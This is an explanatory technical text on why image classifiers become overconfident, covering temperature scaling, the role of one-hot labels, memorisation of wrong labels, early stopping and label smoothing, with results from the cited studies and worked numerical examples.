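Guo et al. (2017) trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, varying depth with 64 filters per layer and varying width with 14 layers. Increasing either depth or width lowered the error rate but substantially raised the expected calibration error (ECE). They suggested that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident, and that a larger network can reduce the loss more.

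Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the activations inside a network to make training easier, had a similar effect. Guo and colleagues found that it made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, regardless of the learning rate, and they could not explain why.

A 110-layer ResNet became better calibrated as weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, was increased. Its calibration kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. This fits the account above, because weight decay directly opposes the growth of the weights. The best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much weight decay as earlier ones, partly because batch normalisation seemed to make it unnecessary.

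Guo and colleagues claimed only that these changes were associated with miscalibration, not that any of them caused it. Some networks were also well calibrated, such as a 152-layer ResNet that had an ECE of 0.44% on a dataset of house numbers. But its error rate there was about 2%, so its average confidence could not have been more than about two points above its accuracy.

### Temperature scaling

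If overconfidence comes mainly from logits that are too large overall, dividing them all by one number should remove most of it. Guo and colleagues tested this remedy, which they called temperature scaling. After training the network, the developer freezes its weights and runs it on a validation set of labelled examples held out from training. The developer then finds the number T, called the temperature, that gives the lowest NLL on those examples when dividing every logit by T. The network uses the same T for all new inputs.

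With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and −2 become 1, 0.5 and −1, and the probabilities change from 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 to 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

| Dataset and network | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet 110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet 40 | 10.37% | 1.18% |
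| ImageNet, ResNet 152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Bird species, ResNet 50 | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| 20 News (articles by topic), averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |

Temperature scaling lowered the ECE in 18 of the 19 combinations of dataset and network that Guo and colleagues tried. The exception was a set of news articles on which the network was already well calibrated. More flexible corrections did no better. When they fitted a separate multiplier for each class, the multipliers came out nearly equal. A full matrix that could mix the logits overfitted the validation set and raised the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet to 25.5%.

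Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* that dividing the logits by a temperature T has the same effect as dividing the last-layer weights by T. For eight image classifiers, they found best temperatures between 1.07 and 2.14. These are all above 1, which means every network was overconfident. They also tried a simpler rule, choosing T so that the average confidence on the validation set equals the accuracy. It gave almost the same temperatures and slightly lower or equal ECE for all eight networks.

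Some miscalibration remains even after the logits are rescaled. Temperature scaling reduced a VGG network's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 19.9% to 5.3%. Another network on the same dataset improved only from 5.3% to 4.6%, and its best temperature was 1.07, so its logits were already about the right size.

According to *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), temperature scaling and its successors all assume one-hot labels in the calibration set. If those are majority labels, a network that correctly outputs 0.7 for blurry photographs of cats looks underconfident, because the majority label for such photographs is "cat" more than 70% of the time. Fitting a temperature to these labels then makes the network overconfident.

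### Newer architectures

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that networks would become worse calibrated as they became larger and more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The most accurate included Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixers; neither uses convolutions. Both were better calibrated on ImageNet than the 2017 networks, and the advantage remained after temperature scaling.

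Within most families, larger networks had a lower error rate but still had a higher ECE after temperature scaling. But differences between families were too large for size to explain. At the same accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of ResNets, at any size. The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences either. After temperature scaling, one BiT network had an ECE of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% when pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was responsible but did not identify which part of it.

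Trends of this kind depend on how researchers compute the ECE. Minderer and colleagues got opposite answers with few bins and with many when they tested whether more accurate BiT networks were better or worse calibrated. Having few samples in each bin inflates the estimate, and does so more for less accurate networks. The comparison between families also held under other measures, including NLL.

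*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer image classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively.

Underconfidence unexpectedly helped calibration on corrupted images. Networks lose accuracy on blurred or noisy images faster than they lose confidence, so a network that starts out underconfident can become better calibrated. For EVA, a temperature fitted on clean images removed this initial underconfidence and raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the second most severe level of corruption and 3.4 points at the most severe.

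This does not rule out one-hot labels as a cause of overconfidence, because modern training often softens the targets, either through label smoothing or by mixing pairs of images and their labels. Minderer and colleagues found that the one clearly underconfident family in their study was also the only one trained with label smoothing. Hekler and colleagues listed architecture, pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence they found, but did not separate their effects. When they fine-tuned networks on four sets of medical images, including X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers. On corrupted skin images, ConvNeXt and BEiT lost calibration along with accuracy, as older networks do. They concluded that the robustness on ImageNet came from training rather than from the architecture.

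### How much is the label to blame?

Overconfidence does not require a very large network or an infinite logit. Clarté and colleagues cite theoretical work in which simple regression models are overconfident despite having fewer parameters than training examples. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites some of the same work as evidence that having too many parameters is not the only cause of overconfidence.

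Suppose three blurry photographs look the same to a network, and each gets a label drawn at random, "cat" with probability 0.7 and "dog" with probability 0.3. If the labels split two to one, the output that best fits them gives 2/3 to the majority class. That class is cat 70% of the time and dog 30% of the time, so a new photograph of this kind belongs to it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The network is therefore overconfident, with confidence 0.67 and accuracy 0.58, even though its logits are finite. The error comes from learning the probabilities from only three random labels. One-hot labels are partly responsible, since a target of (0.7, 0.3) would have given the right probabilities from a single photograph.

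The stronger claim, that one-hot labels make overconfidence unavoidable, is easier to test. If it were true, changing anything other than the labels would not reduce overconfidence.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gives the loss a minimum at finite weights even with one-hot labels. In the ten-class example, adding 0.005g² to the loss puts the minimum at a gap of about 5.1, where the correct class has a probability of 0.95. A penalty ten times weaker puts it at 7.1, with a probability of 0.993. The strength of the penalty therefore sets the confidence. The strength that gives the best calibration need not give the best accuracy, and in Guo and colleagues' experiment it did not.

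**Stopping early.** A network trained for less time has smaller weights, but it has also learned less. Minderer and colleagues pretrained copies of a BiT network for different numbers of steps and then trained each on ImageNet. A copy with longer pretraining had an error rate of 17.6% and an ECE of 2.8%, while one with shorter pretraining had an error rate of 23.2% and an ECE of 1.9%. Losing more than five points of accuracy to reduce ECE by less than one point isn't worthwhile, especially since temperature scaling doesn't reduce accuracy. Soudry and colleagues also advise against stopping when the validation loss starts to rise, since the error rate can keep falling after that.

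In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) kept one-hot labels and cross-entropy and changed only the final layer's learning rate, setting it lower than the rest of the network's. They reasoned that the final layer can act as a calibrator if it adapts more slowly than the layers that feed it. On CIFAR-100, the change lowered a ResNet's test NLL from 2.98 to 1.08 and raised its accuracy from 65.0% to 70.5%. Temperature scaling lowered the NLL only to 1.78, and label smoothing also did less well than the slower final layer.

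That gain is large partly because the starting point was weak. In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, Horowitz and Gal (2026) trained a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-100 with ordinary cross-entropy and got an NLL of 0.88, better than Kalampalikis and colleagues' improved network. On CIFAR-10, the slower layer lowered the NLL from 0.64 to 0.38, the same as temperature scaling, but reduced accuracy by about half a point. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it reduced accuracy by more than five points. Still, the experiment shows that changing one optimiser setting can greatly affect calibration without any change to the labels.

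**Focal loss** multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class and γ is a constant, often 2. With γ = 2, the factor is about 0.003 at a gap of g = 5 in the ten-class example. A one-hot label still has no finite optimum, but the loss at wide gaps is roughly (9e^(−g))³, so late in training the gap grows like (log t)/3 instead of log t.

Focal loss also changes the optimal prediction when labels are uncertain. If an image is labeled cat with probability 0.70 and dog with probability 0.30, expected cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives cat a probability of 0.70, while expected focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 0.58. This bias towards low confidence can offset overconfidence from other sources, but it can also make the network underconfident.

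Horowitz and Gal's experiments contain examples of both. The numbers below are test NLLs with and without temperature scaling. Covertype is a tabular dataset for predicting forest type from map data.

| Dataset and model | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Cross-entropy, scaled | Focal loss, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.197 | 0.157 | 0.158 | 0.157 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.878 | 0.846 | 0.849 | 0.845 |
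| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.879 | 0.768 | 0.807 | 0.768 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.470 | 1.496 | 1.442 | 1.495 |
| Covertype, small network | 0.252 | 0.365 | 0.248 | 0.293 |

In the first two rows, scaling with a single temperature gives cross-entropy almost all of the improvement that focal loss achieved. In the third, focal loss keeps a clear advantage after scaling, so it must have improved more than the size of the logits. On Tiny-ImageNet and Covertype, focal loss was worse than cross-entropy both before and after scaling. Across the training methods Horowitz and Gal compared on the CIFAR datasets, ECE ranged from 2.2% to 6.3% before temperature scaling and from 0.5% to 1.1% after it. Much of the difference in ECE between these methods is therefore a difference in overall confidence, which a single temperature can remove.

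Horowitz and Gal's method keeps cross-entropy and one-hot labels but adds a penalty when the network gives very different probabilities to images that it represents as similar. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, this lowered the NLL from 0.878 to 0.803 without temperature scaling, and from 0.849 to 0.794 when both networks had it. Temperature scaling alone cannot produce the second improvement because it applies the same correction to every image. The penalty in effect lets each image's output depend on the outputs for similar images as well as on its own label, which adds some of the information that a one-hot label leaves out.

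Applying squared loss directly to the logits, without a softmax, separates the effect of the label from that of the loss. The loss on an example is Σ (z(k) − q(k))², where z(k) is the logit for class k and q(k) is its one-hot label. This is 0 when the correct logit is 1 and the others are 0, and raising the correct logit to 2 increases the loss as much as lowering it to 0. Soudry and colleagues cite squared loss as an example of a loss with a finite minimum, in contrast to cross-entropy. The unbounded growth of the logits therefore comes from combining one-hot labels with softmax cross-entropy, not from the labels alone. Computing the squared error on softmax probabilities would bring the problem back, since a probability of 1 needs an infinite gap between the correct logit and the others.

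A finite minimum doesn't guarantee good calibration. If labels are random draws, squared loss, like cross-entropy, is lowest on average when each output equals the true probability of its class. But Minderer and colleagues note that minimising either loss produces a perfectly calibrated model only with unlimited data. With limited data, squared loss stops the logits from growing once the network has fitted its labels, but the network can still memorise them.

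## Overfitting in predicted probabilities and memorised labels

"Overfitting" can mean that a network classifies new images less accurately as training goes on, or that it gives worse probabilities for them. A network's predicted classes can improve while its probabilities get worse. One-hot labels clearly contribute to the worse probabilities. Their effect on classification is less clear, and most of the evidence suggests that wrong labels cause the drop in accuracy instead.

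### Rising loss and falling error

Guo and colleagues tracked test error and test negative log-likelihood (NLL) while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Both dropped immediately when they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value at epoch 250. The NLL then began to climb, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that large networks overfit in their probabilities rather than in their predicted classes.

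Suppose a network classifies 100 test photographs as cats or dogs at two points in training, with the same confidence in every answer.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71 | 73 |
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Loss on a correct answer | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Loss on a wrong answer | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| Average loss | 0.63 | 1.25 |

The later network gets two more photographs right, but its average loss doubles, and its 27 wrong answers account for 99% of that loss. A few extreme mistakes can have the same effect. A single wrong answer with confidence 0.9999 has a loss of 9.2, about as much as 900 correct answers with confidence 0.99 combined.

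In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the loss into refinement error, which would remain after the best possible correction of the network's probabilities, and calibration error, which is the rest. In the example, the best correction sets the confidence equal to the accuracy. The earlier network then has a refinement error of 0.60 and a calibration error of 0.02, and the later one has 0.58 and 0.67. The later network is slightly better at telling cats from dogs, but its loss is higher because its confidence is poorly calibrated. When Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the two errors similarly reached their lowest points at different epochs.

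### Fitting random labels

A network can lower its training loss by learning what cats look like, or by learning which label belongs to each particular photograph. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the second possibility a formal definition. The memorisation of a training example is

Pr[network trained with the example predicts its label] − Pr[network trained without it predicts its label],

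where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. For a typical photograph of a cat this is close to 0, because the other cats are enough to get it right. For a cat with the label "truck" it is close to 1 if the network fits the label, since nothing else in the data would lead to that answer.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much networks can memorise by replacing every training label with a random class while keeping the architecture and training settings the same. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or data augmentation.

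| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All three networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. On ImageNet, an Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. With weight decay and dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), it still fitted 91.18%. On CIFAR-10, networks could also fit labels for images made of random noise.

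With one-hot labels, a network can reach nearly the same low training loss whether the label "cat" is correct, doubtful or picked at random, because the target gives "cat" a probability of 1 in every case. A training loss near zero is therefore no evidence that the labels are right.

The experiment does not show that one-hot targets cause memorisation. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any chosen output for each of n inputs with d dimensions. That is about 102,000 weights for their CIFAR-10 images, and their small Inception network had 1.65 million. The proof allows any real numbers as outputs, so a large enough network could fit random soft targets as well. The result shows that a limit on what an architecture can fit is too weak to explain why deep networks generalise, but as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, it does not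 show that they cannot.

### Clean labels first, wrong labels later

Networks fit real data differently from random data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different starting points. The network consistently classified many of the real images correctly and many others incorrectly, whereas random examples differed much less in difficulty. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and memorise afterwards. They also found that well-tuned regularisation, such as dropout, could make random data harder to fit without reducing accuracy on real data.

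The same order appears when only some labels are wrong. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 after randomly flipping 40% of the labels. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it switched to the wrong labels. In a separate experiment with 20% wrong labels, *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) reports that a network had memorised almost all of them by epoch 50.

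The gradient on each logit, predicted probability minus target, explains this order. Suppose a training set has 100 similar photographs of cats, 20 of them labelled "dog", and the network initially gives cat a probability of 0.5 for each one. The gradient on the cat logit is −0.5 for each of the 80 correct labels and 0.5 for each of the 20 wrong ones, which adds up to −30. Gradient descent therefore raises the cat logit for all 100 photographs, including the 20 labelled "dog".

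When the probability of cat reaches 0.8, the 80 correct labels contribute −16 to the gradient and the 20 wrong ones contribute 16. A network that could not tell the photographs apart would stop there. But each wrong label has a gradient four times as large as each correct one. If the network can use a background detail to pick out the 20 photographs, it lowers its loss by predicting dog for them.

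Liu and colleagues proved that even a linear classifier with two classes and many input dimensions at first gets better at predicting the true classes of wrongly labelled examples, but eventually memorises every wrong label. This happens because the gradients from correctly labelled examples shrink during training while those from wrongly labelled ones grow. To prevent memorisation in deep networks, they added a term to the loss that pulls each output towards the network's earlier outputs for the same image.

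### The cost of a wrong label

An uncertain label does limited damage even when the image is clear. Suppose annotators give a sharp photograph of a cat the soft target (0.6, 0.4) for cat and dog. If a network fits this target and gives the same output for a similar new photograph of a cat, its prediction is still correct and its loss is 0.51. If the label is instead a one-hot "dog" and the network learns to predict dog with probability 0.99, its prediction for the new photograph is wrong and its loss is 4.6. That loss grows as the network fits the wrong label more closely.

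Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, worked out the average effect. Suppose a share a of the training labels is correct in a two-class problem, and the network gives probability p to whichever label each image has. Against the true labels, its average loss is

−a log p − (1 − a) log(1 − p).

The loss is lowest when the model's confidence, p, equals the share of correct labels, a. If every label is correct, the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. If any are wrong, it eventually grows without limit. With 10% wrong labels, the loss is 0.33 at p = 0.9, 0.47 at p = 0.99 and 0.92 at p = 0.9999.

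Chen and colleagues assume that the loss on new images is about the same as the loss on the training images with their labels corrected. This is a strong assumption, because it means that a network that has memorised a training set with 10% wrong labels also gets 10% of new images wrong. They justify it with a classical bound based on the model's capacity, but Zhang and colleagues' results cast doubt on bounds of that type for large networks. Still, the test losses that Chen and colleagues measured on MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 were close to the formula's predictions.

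### Networks that fit every label and still generalise

A network can fit every one-hot training label and still classify new images well. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, with a test accuracy of 89.31% when trained with random crops of the images and 85.75% with no regularisation. When they made a growing share of the labels random, the test error rose steadily to 90%, the same as random guessing. The targets were one-hot throughout, so the wrong labels caused the rise.

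Wrong labels also affect how test error changes with network size. Test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes roughly where the network is just large enough to fit all its training labels. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports that on MNIST, test error simply fell as the network got wider when the labels were clean, but showed a clear peak when 10% or 20% of them were wrong. According to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), earlier work found that the peak grows with the share of wrong labels. However, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 showed a peak even without added label noise, so such noise is not the whole explanation.

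Even wrong labels do not always make test error rise late in training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, built a training set of 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 automobiles. Each automobile had a fixed random label of "cat" or "dog". They tested networks on 2,000 new cats and dogs. Small or shallow networks did best partway through training and got worse as they fitted the automobiles. Larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every random label, and hardly got worse after that.

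These networks used squared loss, but the result was similar for five architectures that used cross-entropy and data augmentation. It also broadly held when the researchers gave the random labels to some of the cats and dogs instead, although some networks trained with squared loss then got slightly worse late in training. The researchers measured classification error on the test images, not probabilities, so test NLL could still have risen. With cross-entropy, the training loss kept falling after the networks had fitted every label, which is when confidence tends to grow too high.

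Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analysed a simpler learner, a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training input. A share ε of the training labels is random and the rest follow one linear rule. With many input dimensions, the similarity has a linear part of strength μ₁, which learns the rule, and a part of strength μ⋆ that in effect links each training input only to itself. The second part can absorb a random label without changing predictions elsewhere. Test error falls all the way to an exact fit if

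μ₁/μ⋆ ≤ 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1),

and otherwise it is better to stop early. The limit is 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and 0.83 when 20% are. More noise therefore makes early stopping useful for more kernels, but there are always some for which it doesn't help. Whether large networks learn a representation with similar properties is an open question.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that on arithmetic problems with some wrong answers in the training data, larger models generalised better even after fitting all the wrong answers. In contrast, *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis in which early stopping helps because the network initially learns the shared pattern faster than the noise in the mislabelled examples.

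### Why memorising can help

Feldman argued that memorising some labels is necessary for high accuracy. Classes contain many subgroups, most of them rare. A training set might have thousands of photographs of tabby cats and only one of a hairless cat. If the network does not memorise the label of that one photograph, it may misclassify every other hairless cat.

One example doesn't reveal how common its subgroup is. A photograph could represent a type that makes up one in every 50,000 images, or it could be an oddity that never appears again. Memorising an oddity doesn't help, but an algorithm has to risk doing so to benefit from the rare types. Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, where the frequency of each subgroup is inversely proportional to its rank. In this case, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup, and an algorithm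 that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a photograph is the only one of its kind and its label is probably right, it is best to fit the label, even though this will sometimes mean fitting a mistake. But if one of many tabbies is labelled "dog", the labels of the others show that it is wrong, so memorising it is unnecessary and can do harm.

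Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. Measuring memorisation directly would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 ImageNet networks on random 70% subsets and, for each example, compared the networks trained on it with the rest. About 32% of the examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. They also found 1,462 test images on which at least one memorised training image had a large effect, and for 1,298 of these only one did.

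This is good evidence that memorised examples are useful, but it does not show that fitting mislabelled images helped, because the memorised set contained both mislabelled and unusual images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that memorising errors may lower accuracy when a large share of the labels is wrong.

Feldman's definition depends only on the predicted class. A network that gives a photograph of a hairless cat a probability of 0.7 for "cat" has memorised it as fully as one that gives it 0.9999, provided that the network would have got the photograph wrong without training on it. So a network can get the benefit of memorising without extreme confidence. Feldman and Zhang's work on CIFAR-100 suggests that most memorisation happens in the layers before the last. When they retrained only the last layer on different subsets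 of the training data, they could no longer detect the memorised examples. Temperature scaling, which amounts to rescaling the last layer's weights, would therefore correct a network's confidence without making it forget what it had memorised.

### When to stop training

Early stopping is the traditional remedy for overfitting. The developer evaluates the network on a validation set after each epoch and keeps the version that scores best on a chosen metric. Different metrics can select different versions.

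The benefit of early stopping for accuracy varies. In one of Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet runs, without data augmentation, the best test accuracy during training was 72.57%, compared with 67.18% at the end. This somewhat overstates the gain, because they picked the best epoch using the test set. On CIFAR-10 they saw no benefit. If Boncoraglio and Zdeborová are right, large, deep image classifiers need early stopping for accuracy even less, including when many labels are random.

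Validation loss starts to rise when a network becomes too confident, even if the network is still getting better at telling the classes apart. Berta and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a temperature after every epoch, choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after this correction, and then applying temperature scaling to the chosen network. This method usually picks a later epoch than ordinary early stopping.

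They compared the methods on three image datasets, training two types of network ten times on each. Stopping at the lowest corrected loss generally gave a lower test loss than stopping at the lowest raw loss, even when temperature scaling was applied after both. It was also more reliable than stopping at the highest accuracy. On tabular data, the corrected loss helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results were noisier on small or easy datasets.

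Berta and colleagues also showed why refinement error can fall while calibration error rises, using a linear classifier for two overlapping clouds of points. Refinement error depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while calibration is perfect at exactly one length for each direction. Training may improve the direction but make the vector too long, which temperature scaling can then correct.

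Overshooting is mainly a problem when a network is trained on the same examples many times. According to Berta and colleagues, large models trained with a single pass over their data tend to be well calibrated, but fine-tuning them for several epochs on a smaller dataset often brings the problem back.

### What the one-hot format adds

The clearest fault of one-hot targets is the rise in test NLL. This rise depends on the loss function as well as the labels, and temperature scaling often removes much of it.

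The one-hot format also produces some wrong labels. If the blurry photograph has a 0.70 probability of being a cat, a single label drawn for it will be something else 30% of the time, even if no annotator is careless. A network that memorises "dog" for that photograph has fitted noise that the soft target (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) would not contain. When an annotator mislabels a clear photograph, the format does not cause the error, but it makes the error more harmful by assigning the wrong class a probability of 1.

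There is much less reason to blame one-hot targets for memorisation in general, or for rising classification error. Networks also fit random labels when trained with squared loss, and in the double-descent experiments on MNIST, the peak in test error appeared or disappeared depending on the share of wrong labels, while the targets stayed one-hot.

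## How label smoothing works and what it improves

Label smoothing takes a little probability away from the correct class and shares it equally among all classes. A network can match this target with finite logits, so the loss stops falling once the correct logit is far enough above the others.

### The smoothed target and its optimum

With K classes and a smoothing weight α, usually 0.1, the target for class k becomes

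q′(k) = (1 − α) q(k) + α/K,

where q is the one-hot target. With three classes, the label "cat" becomes (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). With ten classes, the correct class has a target of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this is also the average of a random label, which stays as it is with probability 1 − α and otherwise changes to a class drawn at random from all K.

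Cross-entropy adds up over the target probabilities, so the loss splits into two parts:

L = (1 − α) × (−log p(y)) + α × (−(1/K) Σ log p(k)),

where y is the labelled class. The first part is the ordinary loss. The second is the cross-entropy against a uniform distribution, which is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. For the cat photograph with outputs of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, the ordinary loss is 0.33 and the uniform part is 1.99, so the smoothed loss is 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 1.99 = 0.49.

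The gradient is still the output minus the target, which gives −0.21 for cat, 0.23 for dog and −0.02 for truck. Gradient descent now raises the truck logit, which it lowered with the one-hot label, because truck's probability of 0.013 is below its smoothed target of 0.033. Smoothing therefore pushes dog and truck towards the same probability, dog from above and truck from below.

Training reaches the optimum when every output equals its target. The softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to the exponential of the gap between their logits, so the correct logit must lead each of the others by

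ln[(1 − α + α/K) / (α/K)] = ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α).

For α = 0.1, this gap is ln 91 = 4.51 with 10 classes and ln 9,001 = 9.11 with 1,000. In the earlier ten-class example, where the correct logit exceeds each of the others by g, the smoothed loss is log(1 + 9e^(−g)) + 0.09g. The first term is the one-hot loss, which falls more and more slowly as g grows. The second term adds 0.09 to the loss for each unit of g.

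| Gap | One-hot loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.797 | 0.977 |
| 4.51 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.509 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.900 |

Some implementations share α among only the K − 1 wrong classes, which changes the best gap slightly, to 4.39 with 10 classes. He, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used this version in *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a ResNet on ImageNet with and without smoothing and measured how far the top logit was above the average of the rest on validation images. With smoothing, the gaps centred on the predicted value of about 9.1 and had fewer extremes than without it.

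Smoothing applies the same α to every image, however certain its label. For the blurry photograph with true probabilities (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), it moves the optimum to (0.663, 0.258, 0.078). For any α below 1, smoothing keeps the classes in the same order, so the most probable class does not change, but it does bias the probabilities. The bias adds only 0.007 to the expected NLL of the blurry photograph but 0.069 to that of a sharp one, whose true distribution is (1, 0, 0).

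### Small gains in accuracy

When Szegedy and colleagues added label smoothing to their Inception-v2 network, its top-1 error on ImageNet fell from 23.1% to 22.8%. Its top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the five most probable, fell from 6.3% to 6.1%. They tested on 48,238 images, so the network classified about 145 more images correctly by the top-1 measure.

Two later studies repeated the comparison on other networks. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) trained three networks on three datasets. He et al. added smoothing to an ImageNet training recipe they had already tuned in other ways. The figures below are top-1 accuracies for α = 0.1.

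| Dataset and network | One-hot | Smoothed | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 86.8% | 86.7% | Müller and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 72.1% | 72.7% | Müller and colleagues |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 80.9% | 80.9% | Müller and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50-D | 77.91% | 78.31% | He and colleagues |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 78.19% | 78.40% | He and colleagues |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 72.83% | 72.93% | He and colleagues |

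The gains range from nothing to 0.6 points. Müller and colleagues report a spread of 0.3 points for each of the CIFAR-100 figures, so the largest gain is only twice the spread. The effect also depends on the network: in their separate CIFAR-10 experiment, a ResNet-56 became more accurate as α rose to 0.6, while a smaller AlexNet became slightly less accurate. The gain can be larger outside image classification. In one speech recognition system they cite, smoothing cut the word error rate from 8.9% to about 7%.

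He and colleagues also used their ImageNet networks as starting points for other tasks. Smoothing improved object detection, raising the mean average precision from 79.23 to 80.71. It made segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, slightly worse, lowering the share of correct pixels from 79.25% to 78.64%. They suggested that soft targets blur pixel-level information, but did not test this.

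### Calibration beside temperature scaling

The effect on calibration is much larger. Müller and colleagues compared smoothing with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number after training. The table shows the expected calibration error in percent, with the chosen α or temperature T.

| Network and task | One-hot | Smoothed | One-hot, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
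| ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 2.4% with α = 0.05 | 2.1% with T = 1.9 |
| Inception-v4 on ImageNet | 7.1% | 3.5% with α = 0.1 | 2.2% with T = 1.4 |
| Transformer on English–German translation | 5.6% | 1.9% with α = 0.1 | 1.8% with T = 1.13 |

Temperature scaling did slightly better on all three tasks, although Müller and colleagues did not tune α much on ImageNet. It also takes less compute to adjust, since trying another temperature requires one pass over a validation set, while trying another α requires retraining the network. A developer who only wants better calibration therefore has little reason to prefer label smoothing.

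The smoothing formula does not include a network's accuracy, so good calibration depends on choosing α well. With ten classes and α = 0.1, a network that has learned its targets exactly gives the correct class of each training image a probability of 0.91. Suppose it also gives 0.91 to its top class on a set of new images. It is underconfident by six points if it classifies 97% of them correctly, and overconfident by eleven if it classifies 80% correctly. Such a mismatch may explain why the only clearly underconfident model family in Minderer and colleagues' study was also the only one that used label smoothing.

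### Better translations, worse probabilities

A translation network writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from its vocabulary. In the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, smoothing with α = 0.1 raised the BLEU score for English-to-German translation, which measures overlap with human translations, from 25.3 to 25.8. But perplexity, the exponential of the NLL per token, rose from 4.67 to 4.92, which means the network gave the correct tokens less probability.

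Smoothed targets make perplexity worse because they keep the network from becoming fully confident. Some tokens are nearly certain from the context, such as the second half of a common word. A network trained on one-hot targets can bring its loss on these tokens close to 0. A network trained on smoothed targets learns to give them a probability of about 0.90, so its log loss on each is about −log 0.90 = 0.105. These lower probabilities do not directly reduce BLEU, which depends only on the output words.

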